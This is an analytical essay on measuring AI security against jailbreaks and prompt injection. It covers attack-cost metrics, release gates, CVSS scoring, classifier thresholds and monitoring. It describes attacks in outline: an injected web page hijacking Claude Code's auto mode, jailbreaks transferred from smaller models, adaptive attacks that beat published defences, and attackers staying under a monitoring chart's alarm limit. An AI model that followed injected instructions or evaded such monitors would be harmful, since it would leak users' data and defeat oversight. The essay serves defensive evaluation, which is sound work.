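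AISI found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. If they did, regulators could rely on capability tests. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Those data record success rates, not the hours an attack took, but AISI draws the same conclusion from its own attacks, that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company has put into them.

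### Compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, which lets them compare very different attacks on one scale. They tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters, allowing up to ten steps per harmful request, and recorded the average computation per request at the point where half the requests had succeeded. These are some of their results, in trillions of operations:

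| Model | A cheap attack | An expensive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | never reached half |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 189.0 |

The more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation to break the larger Qwen2.5 model, mostly because that model is about 15 times as large and each step takes about 15 times as much computation. Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. It slightly increased the computation needed for the less compute-intensive attack, but the more compute-intensive one, which had failed on most requests before the training, succeeded on most of them afterward.

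An attacker will normally choose the working method that needs the least computation. By that measure, the larger Qwen2.5 model takes less than three times as much computation to break as the small one, and the safety training increased the computation needed by about 16%. These figures are averages over all kinds of requests, and the amount varies by type. With the low-computation attack, getting the safety-trained model to help with cybercrime took about a fifth of the computation needed to get help with harassment.

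None of these costs would deter anyone. Running the expensive attack on 200 requests took at most about ten hours on one graphics chip, or three minutes per request. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, each request costs at most about ten cents. For a model behind a company's interface, the attacker pays the company's prices, which may have little to do with the number of operations.

### Attack potential

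Smartcard certifiers have for years rated attacks by the combination of time, skill and equipment they require. They follow Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of IT products. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) contains the general rules. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) gives the more detailed point system that assessors use for bank cards and similar devices.

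An attack earns points for the time it takes, the expertise it needs, how much the attacker must know about the card's design, how many cards the attacker needs, and the equipment. Needing special test cards also earns points. Assessors score the work of finding the attack and the work of repeating it on another card from written instructions, then add the two. These are the points for time and expertise:

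| | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |

The total for the easiest successful attack determines the card's rating. In the bands given by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a total of 0 to 15 gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", and 25 to 30 "Moderate". The top band, "High", starts at 31.

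Thiebeauld (2015) scores an attack that extracts a secret key from a chip. An expert with critical design information (6 points) and specialised equipment (3) can find the attack in less than a month (3 for time and 5 for expertise). A proficient person can repeat it in less than a day (3 for time and 2 for expertise), again with specialised equipment (4). The total is 26 points, which is in the Moderate band.

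AISI's 7-hour jailbreak would score far lower. An expert found it in less than a day, which earns 6 points. A layman could probably repeat it from the instructions within an hour, which earns none. The attack needs no secret design information, so the total would be 6, or 13 if the assessors counted the computer as specialised equipment. Without counting the computer, the 10-minute attack would score about 2, because it followed a public method. Neither model would receive a rating on the card scale.

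More effort spent finding a jailbreak wouldn't raise its score much. If experts in several fields took more than four months to find one, it could earn 6 points for time instead of 5. But it would still get only 13 points for time and expertise if a layman could repeat it within an hour.

The bands suit physical cards, which an attacker usually has to break one at a time, so an AI version would need its own bands. But the low score also reflects a real weakness, because a universal jailbreak works for everyone who has the instructions. Similarly, under the smartcard rules, repeating an attack earns no points if the attacker has extracted a master key that all the cards share.

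An AI version should also give credit for quick repairs. Under the smartcard rules, an attack that takes a week doesn't count as practical if the issuer deactivates lost cards within days. A developer who finds and blocks new jailbreaks within hours could reasonably make a similar claim.

### Nash Equilibrium Robustness

The third metric in Kereopa-Yorke's proposal, Nash Equilibrium Robustness (NER), brings the attacker's choices into the calculation through game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The definition is

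NER(A) = minᵢ min ‖sᵢ − sᵢ′‖

where sᵢ is player i's strategy at the equilibrium, sᵢ′ is a deviating strategy, and the second minimum runs over all such deviations. Kereopa-Yorke describes this as the smallest deviation an adversary needs to break the equilibrium and manipulate the system. A higher value is supposed to mean a more robust system.

In a small game that illustrates the problem, the company decides whether a person checks the files its email agent sends out, and an attacker decides whether to attack. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

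| | Attacker stays away | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | 4, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Company doesn't check | 3, 0 | −10, 5 |

The company does better to check whether or not the attacker attacks, because checking also catches the agent's own mistakes. If the company checks, the attacker does better not to attack. Checking and not attacking therefore form a strict equilibrium, meaning that either player would do worse by switching alone.

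If a "deviating strategy" has to benefit the player who adopts it, none exists at equilibrium, and the formula takes the minimum of an empty set. If any different strategy counts, the attacker could attack with a probability of one in a billion, or less. The distance can then be arbitrarily small, so NER is zero, as it is for any equilibrium in a game where players can randomise, however secure the system is.

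Kereopa-Yorke suggests estimating NER as the distance between a player's current strategy and that player's best response, the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. At the equilibrium, both players are already using their best responses: the company checks and the attacker stays away. Both distances are zero, so the safest state gets the lowest possible score.

If the company doesn't check and nobody has attacked yet, each player would gain by switching, so each is as far as possible from the best response. When each strategy is written as a pair of probabilities, the estimate is √2, the highest possible in this game. This gives the company its best score for robustness even though an attacker would gain by attacking.

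A repaired version would measure how far one player can deviate from its strategy before another has a reason to change its own. If the company checks a fraction x of the files, the attacker's average payoff is 5(1 − x) − x, which is positive when x is below 5/6. The company can therefore skip up to one check in six before attacking becomes worthwhile. If the payoff from an unchecked attack were 50 instead of 5, the company could skip only one check in 51.

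This number does fall as the stakes rise, as a measure of robustness should. But to calculate it, the company has to know what an attack costs and what the attacker gains, which requires the kind of data that FAR.AI and AISI collect. The company also has to list the attacker's options in advance, and real attackers may think of others.

### Why cost figures fall

Even if a jailbreak is expensive to find, copying it is nearly free. If a thousand people share the result of a $14,200 search, the cost is $14.20 per person. Some attacks also work on later models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

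Attackers can also develop an attack on a model that is cheaper to run and then use it on their target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with half a billion parameters and used them on one with 8 billion, where they succeeded on 15% of the requests. The smartcard rules account for reuse by withdrawing the points for the time and expertise that went into developing an attack once the certification bodies consider the attack mature. Under that rule, AISI's 7-hour jailbreak would lose all 6 of its points for time and expertise.

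Fixing a jailbreak raises the cost of a successful attack again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't patch their copies, and as AISI points out, users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse.

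Falling prices reduce the cost of an attack even if attack methods don't improve. If the price of a query halved every year, a $14,200 search would cost less than $1,800 after three years. AISI also notes that building a model of a given ability has quickly become cheaper. More developers can then offer that ability, some with weak safeguards, so an attacker may not need to break a well-defended model.

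Better attacking models could lower the cost of expertise in the same way. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations chosen by FAR.AI's expert were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. A model that chose combinations as well as the expert would give anyone that skill for the price of some queries. Testers would then have to measure the cost of an attack again, even if the target model had not changed.

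## How developers can use metrics to choose between designs

Developers can compare two designs without knowing exactly how well a metric predicts real attacks, because they can run the same attacks on both. Suppose the company has two versions of its email agent. Version A reads the whole mailbox and can send mail to anyone. Version B has a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail, and it can send mail only to addresses the company has approved. The developers give both versions the same 500 hostile emails and 500 ordinary tasks, with these (invented) results:

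| | Version A | Version B | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails that succeeded | 15 (3.0%) | 4 (0.8%) | 95% upper bound below 2% |
| Successes that leaked a password or changed a payment | 2 | 0 | None |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 465 (93%) | 455 (91%) | At least 90% |
| Median delay per task | 3.1 seconds | 4.0 seconds | At most 5 seconds |

Version B passes all four tests and version A fails two, so the developers release version B. If both had passed, they could have chosen the one that completed more tasks. If neither had passed, they would have delayed the release.

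The gate uses an upper bound because a version can do well by luck. With no successes in 500 attempts, the bound would be 3/500. Version B had four successes, which raises the numerator to about 9.2, so its true rate could be as high as 1.8%. The bound for version A is 4.6%.

The developers have to fill in the last column before they see the others. Otherwise someone eager to launch version A can look at the results and decide that 3% is tolerable after all, or that the two serious leaks were unlikely to happen in practice. Either argument might be right, but nobody would have made it if the results had been different.

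Version B differs from version A in two ways, so the developers should also find out which change helped. Suppose nine of the 15 successful emails made version A send something to a stranger. The narrower permissions make that impossible however an attacker words the email. The filter stopped two of the other six. If attackers learn to write emails that the filter misses, version B's failure rate on these goals rises to 1.2%, but the nine leaks to strangers stay blocked. An attack success rate counts every blocked email equally, although a block that depends on permissions is likely to last longer than one that depends on recognising an attack.

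### How strict to make the filter

The developers also have to decide how readily the filter should raise an alarm. Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

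The classifier has two stages, and the second rechecks what the first flags. According to figures relayed by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from real use. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, reducing needless interruptions from 850 to 40. But the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial cases of data theft.

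Neither setting is better on both counts, so a developer can't choose between them on the metrics alone. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, which is easier to defend if users would otherwise approve everything. The 17% is also imprecise, since with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared the classifier with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of an approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after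 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users would. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of real permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, and a developer could use that difference to decide what to ask them about.

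### Combining the measurements into one score

Four measurements are harder to compare than one, so it is tempting to add them up. The combined security score that Kereopa-Yorke proposed is such a sum:

Security score = w₁ × SCI + w₂ × LEAIS + w₃ × NER

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Because the metrics have different units, the complexity index dominates the score. The index was about 201,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, while plausible values for the other two metrics were about 3 and 1.4. With equal weights, the score is about 67,000, of which stability and strategic robustness together contribute less than 2.

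Rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 10 would fix that, but the score would still add two metrics that should be low to one that should be high. Take two systems, with equal weights:

| | Complexity (low is good) | Instability (low is good) | Strategic robustness (high is good) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| System Y | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

System X is better than system Y on all three metrics, but both get the same score. Kereopa-Yorke also suggests plotting systems in three dimensions and treating those closest to the origin as the most secure. This method is worse than the score because it ranks system Y, the more fragile one, as more secure, at 7.3 units from the origin compared with 8.5 for system X.

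If the developers replace strategic robustness with 10 minus its value, system X scores 2 and system Y scores 6, and low scores now mean good security. But a sum still allows strength on one scale to offset weakness on another. A system that scores 0, 0 and 9 on the three corrected scales gets the same total as one that scores 3, 3 and 3, even though an attacker would target the weakness that scored 9. Similarly, a weighted score for the email agent could allow faster replies to offset leaked passwords. A release gate with a separate limit for each measurement prevents this.

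A sum makes more sense when everything in it has the same unit, such as money. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, each worth $1 to the company, and a successful attack costs $5,000 on average. Version B completes two percentage points fewer tasks, which costs $20 a day. It also lowers the attack success rate by 2.2 points, which saves an average of $110 per hostile email. Version B is therefore worth using if the company receives more than about one hostile email every five or six days. Nobody knows the exact rate, but the IT department can probably say whether it is higher than that. The calculation depends on the $5,000 estimate, so it is a poor way to decide about rare disasters, where the average loss is mostly a guess.

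Some tests publish a combined score along with its parts. UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, a public test of coding agents, reports a composite score as well as the fractions of injected instructions that an agent resists, of tasks that it completes and of injections that it explicitly flags. A developer can use the composite for a quick look and the parts for the decision. But the April 2026 version has only 35 hostile samples and ten harmless ones. No model raised a false alarm on the ten harmless samples, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

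### CVSS and OWASP's score for AI agents

The security industry has used a combined score for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, still in wide use, an assessor picks labels such as "low" or "high" for several features of the flaw, and each label stands for a number. In the simpler case, where the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the base score is

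exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of four numbers, which represent where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each of the three is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

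Suppose an email can make an agent reveal everything in a mailbox. Anyone on the internet can send it, the attack needs no special conditions or account, and the user doesn't have to click on anything. The exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6. Adding the two gives a score of 7.5.

In 2025 Microsoft gave a higher score, 9.3, to EchoLeak, a real flaw that let an email make its Copilot assistant leak company data. Under the formula, just two judgements can raise a score from 7.5 to 9.3, namely that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker can also alter some data.

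In 2018 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised this arithmetic. "High" is worse than "low", but nothing shows that it is 0.56/0.22 times as bad, and multiplying and adding such numbers gives a result with no clear meaning. For example, a flaw that gives full control of a computer to someone who already has an administrator's account on it scores 6.7, while one that lets anyone on the internet read and alter a little data scores 6.5. It is hard to say what the difference of 0.2 means, or even whether the first flaw is worse.

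Assessors also disagree with one another, and their own ratings change over time. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate flaws again some months after first rating them, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

The usual defence is that a company with thousands of known flaws has to start somewhere, and a rough ranking is better than none. FIRST's analysis of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in a 30-day period in 2023 gives this modest support. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would have fixed about 57% of all flaws and about 82% of the ones attackers tried to exploit, compared with 57% if it had picked the same number at random. However, fewer than 3% of all flaws, selected using EPSS, a statistical model that FIRST trains on records of actual attacks, included about 63% of the ones attackers tried to exploit. CVSS was never meant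 to predict attacks, and FIRST says that it measures severity, not risk. But the comparison suggests that a developer with data on real attacks should use it before trusting a formula.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, partly addresses the objection to the arithmetic. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of labels into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups. The scores come from the resulting order, with some interpolation within each group, so the role of expert judgement is more explicit than in the old formula.

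CVSS is poorly suited to choosing between the two email agents because it doesn't take an attack success rate as an input. The nearest input in version 3.1 is the difficulty of the attack, which has only two settings. Changing it from "low" to "high" lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9, but an assessor might not think that a filter justifies the change. The narrower permissions would lower the score if they limited what an attacker could obtain. Changing the loss of confidentiality from "high" to "low" lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.3.

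OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has been adapting CVSS to AI agents. The 2025 draft of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (version 0.5) rates an agent on ten traits, including its autonomy, its use of tools and its memory. Each trait gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the sum is meant to measure how much the agent amplifies the risk from a flaw. The system averages this sum with the flaw's CVSS score, then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 that depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw.

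Because the draft averages the two scores, a score of 7.5 for the mailbox flaw and 5 for the agent's traits gives at most 6.25. An adjustment meant to amplify severity therefore makes the flaw look less severe than it would in an ordinary program. Raising the CVSS score by a fraction of its distance from 10 would avoid this. Developers can still use the draft to rank flaws in different agents, because an agent with more autonomy gets a higher score than an otherwise identical one with less. It shouldn't be used to compare an agent's flaw with a flaw that has only a CVSS score.

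### What developers publish about prompt injection

Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, give separate prompt injection results for different settings and numbers of attempts, which are more useful for choosing a design than one overall rate. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, safeguards only lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A developer who could build the same product either way would apparently gain more from the restricted environment than from the safeguards. But the newer Opus 4.8 failed in most scenarios of Anthropic's later coding test, which suggests that the earlier attacks on the coding environment were not very strong.

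System cards mostly compare a model with its predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared, and refused malicious requests least often.

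Developers can release a new model only if it is no worse than the last one, which spares them from having to justify a numerical threshold. However, small declines can accumulate. If developers accept a model that is 0.3 percentage points worse because the difference is within the margin of error, and do so ten times, the latest model will be three points worse than the original without any release having failed the test. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference model would prevent this.

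Anthropic has also released a model that failed such a comparison. As the blogger cozypet points out, Opus 4.8 was less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 before Anthropic added its safeguards. Releasing it can still be reasonable, since customers use the model with the safeguards, but a company that builds its own agent on the bare model would need to know about the drop. The distinction between a model and its safeguards also matters for other risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are one model with different safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to anyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A gate for Fable therefore has to test the safeguards, while a gate for Mythos has to depend more on who the users are.

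Outsiders can't check whether a result crosses a developer's threshold if they don't know what the threshold is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. Graders estimated that the work submitted by teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the results did not cross its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks how high the numbers would have had to be to cross it. If the developer doesn't say so beforehand, even a correct decision looks as if the developer made it after seeing the results.

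### No successes in 720 attempts, then ten in 15

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it made the agent take an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data. In auto mode, none of the 720 attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and neither did any on Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts.

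If the 720 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the true success rate for attacks like these at about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are very similar. If all ten always ended the same way, Trajectory Labs would effectively have had 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The appropriate bound is probably between these two figures.

The test also can't show how much auto mode helped. Without permission checks or extra safeguards, Anthropic's latest models failed in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to none could easily be luck. The attacks were probably too weak against these models to distinguish a good safeguard from a useless one. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out that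 this made the attacks new to every model in the test, but it also meant that nobody had designed them to beat Opus 5 or the classifier.

Less than two weeks after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which describes an attack he designed specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack began when the user asked for a summary of a web page and ended with the attacker's program running on the user's computer. It worked in 60% to 80% of his attempts. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five attempts for two versions of the attack and four in five for a third.

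With only three successes in five runs, the true success rate could be anything from about 15% to 95%. But five runs are enough to show that the bound from the earlier test doesn't apply to this attack. If its success rate were 0.4%, the chance of at least three successes in five would be less than one in a million. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems fair. Both results can be correct, because he was looking for one attack that works, while Trajectory Labs was estimating how often a varied collection of attacks works.

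According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called it a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." Anthropic had already recommended in its announcement that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment and controlling what it can send over the network because, he says, the classifier doesn't reliably catch an attack made up of steps that each look harmless. A classifier has to recognise an attack to stop it, while isolation limits the damage from attacks that nobody recognised. The two changes in version B of the email agent differ in the same way.

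Auto mode may still be the right choice for Anthropic, because the alternative was human approval, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that people would have missed far more. A company that handles valuable secrets has a third option, isolation, and the 0.00% figure is not a good reason to forgo it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Rehberger's result is not unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers beat all of the defences.

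Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a lot of computing power and many attempts, so the 90% doesn't predict what would happen to a product that blocks suspicious accounts. But if the filter in version B were one of these 12, it would have looked excellent on the developers' 500 emails.

A release gate should therefore include attacks by people who know the final design and have had time to study it. The developers can set the amount of effort in advance too, for example 40 hours of work by two experienced testers. If the testers find a way in, the developers need to test their repair with new attacks to see whether it blocks more than that one method.

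Anthropic followed this procedure in a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is better evidence of improvement than the 0 of 720, because Apollo's attacks were strong enough that both versions missed some of them.

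### Goodhart's law

A release gate also changes how developers behave. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. The measure stops tracking what it stood for because people find ways to get a better score without making the underlying improvement.

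Developers can get the attack success rate below 2% by making the agent more secure, but also by training the filter on the 500 test emails, so that it recognises those and little else, or by making the agent refuse anything unusual. An agent that refuses too much will not meet the limit on ordinary tasks. To prevent developers from training on the test emails, someone outside the team has to keep them secret, as Trajectory Labs and Apollo did. Some of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* probably failed for a similar reason. Their designers had both developed and tested them against known attacks.

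Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone is honest. Suppose the gate requires at most five successful attacks in 500 hostile emails, and every version the developers build has a true attack success rate of 2%. Each version has only a 6.5% chance of passing. But if the team tries 20 versions, with small changes to the instructions each time, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. The developers would then release that version believing they had halved the rate, although it passed by luck and its true rate is still 2%.

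Keeping the test emails secret doesn't prevent this, because the team only needs to learn the scores. The remedy is to test the chosen version once more, on 500 emails that weren't used to choose it. Its earlier luck no longer helps, so its chance of passing is back to 6.5%.

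## How operators can use metrics to monitor a running system

Operators can't do much with the metrics that developers use to compare designs. The complexity index changes only when someone alters the model, which a checksum of the model file would detect more reliably. An attack success rate requires a count of attempted attacks, which live traffic doesn't provide. If the company's email agent leaked two files this month, the operator doesn't know whether that took five hostile emails or 5,000.

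### What an operator can observe

| Indicator | Example for the email agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | Emails that a filter marks as containing hidden instructions | Many flagged emails are harmless, and the filter misses some attacks |
| Blocked actions | Attempts to send a file to an unapproved address | The agent's ordinary mistakes count too |
| Confirmed incidents | Leaks that an investigator has verified | Leaks that nobody found are missing |
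| Time to detect | Hours from a leak to its discovery | Leaks that nobody found are missing here too |
| Time to repair | Hours from discovery to a working fix | A hasty fix looks better than a thorough one |
| Scheduled re-testing | Share of 200 planted hostile emails that the filter catches | Real attackers may write better emails |

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish in their NIST guide between leading indicators, which track events that come before incidents, and lagging indicators, which track outcomes. Confirmed incidents are a lagging indicator. For an email agent, blocked actions are probably the most useful leading indicator. If the agent suddenly starts trying to send files to strangers, an attacker may already have got past the filter and the model's own resistance, even though no file has left the company.

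Average detection times can be misleading. Suppose the company takes one hour to find each of nine leaks and 60 days to find a tenth. The mean time to detect is then 145 hours, although the median is one hour. Before the company found the tenth leak, the mean was also one hour, so finding it makes the company's record look much worse even though the company now knows more about its leaks.

Operators don't know how many attacks live traffic contains, but they can plant a known number and measure what share the filter catches. If it caught 190 of 200 planted emails last month and 170 of 200 this month, the drop is too large to be chance, and someone should find out what changed. The quality of the planted emails also matters. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a badly designed phishing test can produce a better score while revealing less about whether staff would recognise a good fake.

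They also recommend collecting a measure more often when the thing it measures changes quickly. The IT department might count flags every hour and run planted attacks every month, with an extra run whenever someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. Where possible, the person who collects the data should not own it, to avoid a conflict of interest. For example, a team whose bonus depends on the number of incidents shouldn't decide what counts as one.

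Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) includes corrective action in its description of a measurement programme, and warns that such programmes can fail without support from the people who control resources. For the email agent, someone on duty needs the authority to cut off its access to tools.

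### Setting the alarm level

Many detectors give each message a score, and the operator chooses the threshold that sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. The number of false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. This happens even though the detector is quite accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

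The operator can move the alarm level. If the scores of harmless and malicious conversations both follow bell curves of the same width, the same detector could give any of these results:

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms a day | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 85 | 8% |
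| 0.001% | 100 | 68 | 40% |

The best level depends on the cost of false alarms and missed attacks, so it isn't necessarily the last row, where the alarms are most believable. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, at a cost of $5, and each missed attack costs $5,000. Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 9,000 false alarms, which cost $45,000 to check, and catches ten more attacks, which saves $50,000. Moving to 1% costs another $450,000 and saves only $20,000. If the operator can find about 105 people to check the alarms, it should therefore stay near 0.1%, even though 99% of the alarms at that level are false.

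The term "false positive rate" usually means the share of harmless events that a detector flags, which is 0.1% in the second row. Schroeder and colleagues define it as the share of positive reports that were wrong, which is 99% for the same detector on the same day. A contract that promised a false positive rate below 1% would need to define the term.

Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find attacks the detector missed. At the 0.1% setting, the detector misses five attacks a day among almost 10 million conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million conversations to find one.

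The company with the email agent has an easier job. It receives 2,000 harmless emails a day, so a filter that flags 0.1% of them raises about two false alarms a day. If one hostile email arrives every five days, about ten in 11 alarms are still false, but one person can check them all quickly.

### Adding a second check

A large service can have another program recheck the flags before a person sees them. Suppose a slower detector re-examines the 10,095 flagged conversations, confirms 95% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless conversations. That leaves 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so almost half are now real, but the service misses five more attacks a day. It could offset some of that loss by making the first detector more sensitive, since a false flag now takes a little computation instead of a person's time.

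This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. The harmless conversations that reach the second detector are those the first wrongly flagged as malicious. If both rely on the same cues, the second will flag far more than 1% of them.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are detectors that work in two stages and are trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

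The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model whose score the system averages with the probe's. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared over 99% of the exchanges it received. Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different detectors ranked known jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings did with each other, which probably explains why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

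### Watching the total

An operator can also learn from the number of flags without checking each one. If a service normally gets 50 flags an hour and they arrive independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 7. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s to spot production faults, plots the count and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the mean, which makes the upper limit about 71. The count would exceed that limit by chance in roughly one hour in 500, or once every three weeks.

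The chart would immediately show a burst of hundreds of attacks, but a patient attacker can stay below the limit. Five extra flags an hour raise the average to 55, and the count then passes the hourly limit of 71 in only about one hour in 60. Daily totals help. The service expects 1,200 flags a day, with an upper limit of about 1,304, and the attacker's extra 120 would push the total past that limit on about two days in three. One extra flag an hour would usually escape the daily chart too, and an attack that the detector misses adds nothing to either chart. The charts therefore can't replace checking individual flags.

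A count below the lower limit of 29 also deserves attention. Attackers may have given up, or the detector may have stopped working. Operators can plant attacks to find out which.

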